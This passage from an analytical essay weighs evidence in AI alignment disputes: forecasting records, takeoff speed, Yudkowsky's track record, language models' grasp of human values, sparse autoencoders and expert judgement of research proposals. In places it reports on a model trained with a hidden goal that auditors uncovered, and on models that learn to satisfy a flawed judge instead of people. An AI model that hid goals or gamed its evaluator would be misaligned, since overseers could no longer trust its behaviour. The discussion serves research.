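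Under the logarithmic rule, the specialists scored six bits better on these four questions. A reader who had trusted both groups equally and treated the questions as independent would now favour the specialists by 65 to 1. But a single mistake, expecting AI to progress slowly, probably explains all four misses, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

The specialists also had no such advantage outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists forecast that machines would take 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air a year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart,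 which could easily be chance. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own technology, which was correct for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, the AI specialists' good results are little evidence of how well they understood AI.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the rule that extends the current trend.

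The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views on long-run risk to believe. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasters with the best records therefore gave much the same estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe as those with the worst.

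This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use prediction records to decide whom to trust about AI catastrophe. The records still have some value, because 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly, especially when a rule that predicts no change does so well on them, and a modest correlation may not show up in such a rough measure. More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent, so a yes would put the specialists ahead by 3.2 bits and a no would put the superforecasters ahead by 0.12.

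The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from two camps. One camp put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the other put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the camps. Five independent questions as good as that would still leave more than three-quarters of the gap.

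### How fast AI takes off

Some alignment disputes are old enough for events to have tested them. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team with little computing power has some deep insights and writes a program clever enough to improve its own code. An intelligence explosion follows, although AI has barely affected the world until then. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data.

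In 2018, Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow, by which he meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The word "slow" is confusing because he expected AI to transform the economy earlier than Yudkowsky did. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo judges that events have vindicated Christiano's arguments for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. The evidence certainly counts against the basement scenario. OpenAI used 10,000 specialised chips to train GPT-3 in 2020, and AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. But Christiano predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Neither has happened yet, so his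 prediction remains open.

AI research has since sped up, at least by some measures. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and the same separate coding agent ran them all. Sherburn then measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The trend in the models' final scores, however, did not change.

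Anthropic has a formal definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 5 November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that the company had told investors it might soon meet this definition. Five days later, Anthropic said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research.

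Christiano's supporters can say that this is the gradual build-up he described, in which AI contributes a little to AI research, then more, and people can measure the change as it happens. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that he was wrong about the basement but right about the explosion, which may be just beginning. Christiano's latest forecasts could also contradict his 2018 prediction that the world economy would double over four years before it doubled in one. If the superintelligence he now thinks possible within a year soon doubled the economy in a single year, there would have been no time for the four-year doubling.

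The credit Ngo gives Christiano is therefore fair for one comparison, between the progress of the past 18 years and what Yudkowsky expected in 2008. Hanson deserves some of it too, for stressing computing power and data a decade earlier. But Garfinkel notes that Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing down facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

### An audit of Yudkowsky's record

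Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, used the 2008 debate as one of six examples in his post. Yudkowsky had begun to write as if AI were almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers believed it because Yudkowsky did. He argued that newcomers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other clever people who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the risk this century at a few per cent.

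In two of the examples, the predicted dates had already passed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought people were virtually certain to misuse it deliberately. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the basement scenario and two other examples, Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had placed too much trust in his arguments, though other researchers still defended those arguments. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of this record.

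Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists some years earlier, and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident prediction had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, then added the warning because he realised he couldn't show they were representative and didn't want to spend the time on a thorough count.

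Critics answered that they could write an equally damaging post about any other leading figure. This is a strong objection, because a list of somebody's misses has the same defect as a list of vindicated outsiders. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned his early writing. That gives some reason to expect he won't repeat the mistakes, but they still count as misses in his forecasting record.

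Ngo objected to the whole method. He argued that a mixed record comes with working on new questions, and that most people without one have never made a big claim. He preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his general picture very seriously. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities. He later added that people sometimes get to an idea first because overconfidence leads them to believe it before there is good evidence.

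Ngo and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, then tried to work out how much Yudkowsky's record matters to a grantmaker. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 99.99 per cent. If the chance is that high, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is useful in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance is 50 per cent, preventing the pandemic is useful in half of all futures. A funder's estimate of the value of pandemic prevention would therefore change by a factor of 5,000 depending on which probability the funder believed.

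Ngo thought nobody should use another person's opinion so directly. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind some project and everyone else is 10 per cent sure. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, give it 30 per cent of the weight, and arrive at 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or about 20 per cent. That is only twice the 10 per cent the funder would have used by ignoring him. Yudkowsky's record therefore matters much more to funders who would otherwise adopt his probabilities than to funders who average several people's views.

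Someone could do the audit properly by choosing a set of Yudkowsky's texts before looking for errors in them, recording every prediction, and doing the same for Hanson, Christiano and a few of Yudkowsky's critics. The main difficulty would be that hardly any of the older predictions came with probabilities.

### What language models' grasp of human values showed

Disputes about the past are even harder to settle when people disagree about what somebody claimed. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had expected it to be very hard to obtain a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would. GPT-4 could already do this fairly well. When asked whether a described situation was good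 or bad, it usually gave a sensible answer that people could read and check. Barnett concluded that one obstacle had been overcome much sooner than MIRI expected, and that its researchers should have become more optimistic.

MIRI's researchers replied that they had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky said that, if asked years earlier, he would have predicted that a superintelligence would be very good at predicting human text. In his view, the difficulty was always making an AI want what people value, and an AI can describe human values perfectly without caring about them. His colleague Rob Bensinger pointed out that MIRI had explicitly said in its first technical research agenda, from 2014, that poor understanding of language was not the problem.

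A story that Yudkowsky published in 2007 helps explain the confusion. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a wish-granting machine to get her far away from it. The machine blows up the building, which throws her body a long way. Many readers took the story to mean that machines will misinterpret requests. On that reading, GPT-4 is good news, because it would know that the man wanted his mother alive. Bensinger agreed that the machine in the story was bad at language, but said the argument didn't depend on this, because even a machine that could hold a conversation would still need someone to give it the right goals.

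Barnett had anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but said he was talking about a function that people can inspect and use as a training target. A superintelligence's private understanding would not help with that, because by the time it existed it would be too late to build a safe one. GPT-4 arrived long before any superintelligence, and developers can use its judgements to train other models.

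Barnett has the better case on timing. Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science, and that this gave them reason to revise some of their ideas about AI. MIRI has the better case on what its central argument was. Nobody knows yet whether judgements like GPT-4's are good enough as a training target for much more capable systems. A model trained against a flawed judge may learn to satisfy the judge instead of the people whose values the judge is supposed to represent, and the flaws may matter more as the model gets better at finding them.

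The two sides spent much of the discussion searching old essays for quotations. Yudkowsky wished somebody had archived all the old conversations in one place so that he could show what he had expected, but a few dated forecasts would have shown this better.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers should find it easier to settle disputes about a method they can already run. Sparse autoencoders are one such method, used to find interpretable features inside an AI model. At each step, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of several thousand numbers, most of which respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by combining a few items from a much larger set. The training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many items at once. Researchers hope that each item, called a feature, will stand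 for something a person can recognise.

In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one of its models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened that feature, the model claimed to be the bridge. Alignment researchers hoped that such features would one day let them detect deception without trusting what a model writes.

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had complained since early 2023 that people in this field judged their tools by whether the results looked convincing, when they should test whether the tools beat simpler methods at something useful. Two weeks before Anthropic's paper came out, he wrote down ten predictions about its contents, with probabilities. He correctly expected impressive-looking examples. He also gave chances of 5 to 25 per cent to seven practical achievements, such as using the features to detect unusual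 inputs. By his account, the paper contained none of these.

Casper said the paper had fallen short of his expectations, and he began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work was more about looking responsible than about practical safety. His predictions give little support for that worry. If the seven achievements were independent, his probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none would appear. The predictions also tested only what Anthropic chose to publish, which may differ from what the method can do.

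Other doubts came from experiments. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activations. When researchers replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed much of what GPT-4 uses. In January 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and for one large autoencoder only about 30 per cent of the features matched between runs. If the features were the model's real concepts, one would expect far more of them to match.

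In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the kind of test that Casper had asked for. The team compared how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes, a much simpler method, could detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, using weights learned from labelled examples. The probes did better, and training autoencoders specially on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

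The team announced that it would make basic research on the method a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. This was hard for the team to say, since it had released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use the year before. The announcement is also a good example of researchers reporting a failure in their own line of work while others could still act on the news.

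Supporters of the method can reply that the test favoured probes. The DeepMind researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, whereas an autoencoder can find things that nobody thought to label. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should use the method to discover unknown concepts and use other tools to act on known ones. An exercise that Sam Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic provides some evidence for this. Three teams uncovered a hidden goal that the organisers had trained into a model. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, but also searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its goal, so the exercise doesn't show that the autoencoders were necessary.

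People still use the method but expect less of it. In December 2025, DeepMind released a larger collection of autoencoders and related tools. That same month, its interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to understand models completely to working on practical problems. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used features from sparse autoencoders to examine episodes in which the model wavered between two answers and seemed distressed. Casper was right that the method needed comparison with simpler ones, but it would have been wrong to dismiss it as useless.

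This dispute produced clearer answers than the argument over takeoff, and did so in about two years, because DeepMind's researchers chose a task and a rival method before they knew the result. They could do this only because the claim could be tested on today's models. Nobody can yet run the same comparison for detecting deception in a system much more capable than its overseers.

### Judging research before the results arrive

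Events may settle many alignment disputes late or never, but the field could still reward good work early if experts can recognise it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether they can. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experimental research on AI safety, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four readers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

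Before the discussions, two researchers who had read the same two proposals agreed about which was better 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion didn't improve this in general, and afterwards researchers agreed with colleagues from outside their own pair 49 per cent of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 per cent, only when the researcher making the choice had talked it over and then reported strong confidence. Researchers were that confident about fewer than one in five of their choices.

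Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing. More time or better writing would probably fix these. But 23 per cent came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21 per cent from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A committee judging an early objection to a safety method would face the same two problems.

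These results may make experts look worse than they are. Some of the researchers judged topics outside their speciality. One model also wrote all the proposals, and several rounds of filtering removed the weaker ones, so many pairs may have been nearly equal in quality. Referees should find it much easier to distinguish a careful objection from nonsense.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because a confident researcher had scored one proposal in each pair at least two points higher than the other. They estimated that other researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time. On so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would have roughly an even chance of reaching 60. Fable 5 probably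 did a little better than guessing, because its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it spent more effort on reasoning. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, since the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not.

Newer models have not improved on this. When Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two other new models scored near chance. Yet the best model Sherburn tested was better than human experts at choosing experiments, probably because Sherburn's models got a result after each experiment and could correct themselves, whereas a judge of proposals gets no such feedback. An AI referee might therefore help check an objection that somebody can test today, but for now it would be a poor judge of which research on future systems deserves support.

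The researchers' labels are also limited because they record which proposals experts preferred, and the experts could all be wrong. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, measured quality by how fast papers gather citations. Models did badly on that too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. A better test would be to carry out the research. Opus 4.6 modelled its proposals on human ones that allowed one or two researchers four months and up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, computing for all 50 proposals in the 92 pairs would cost at most $3 million, plus salaries. A funder who paid for both the proposals the experts liked and the ones they rejected could find out whether the experts' judgement was any good.
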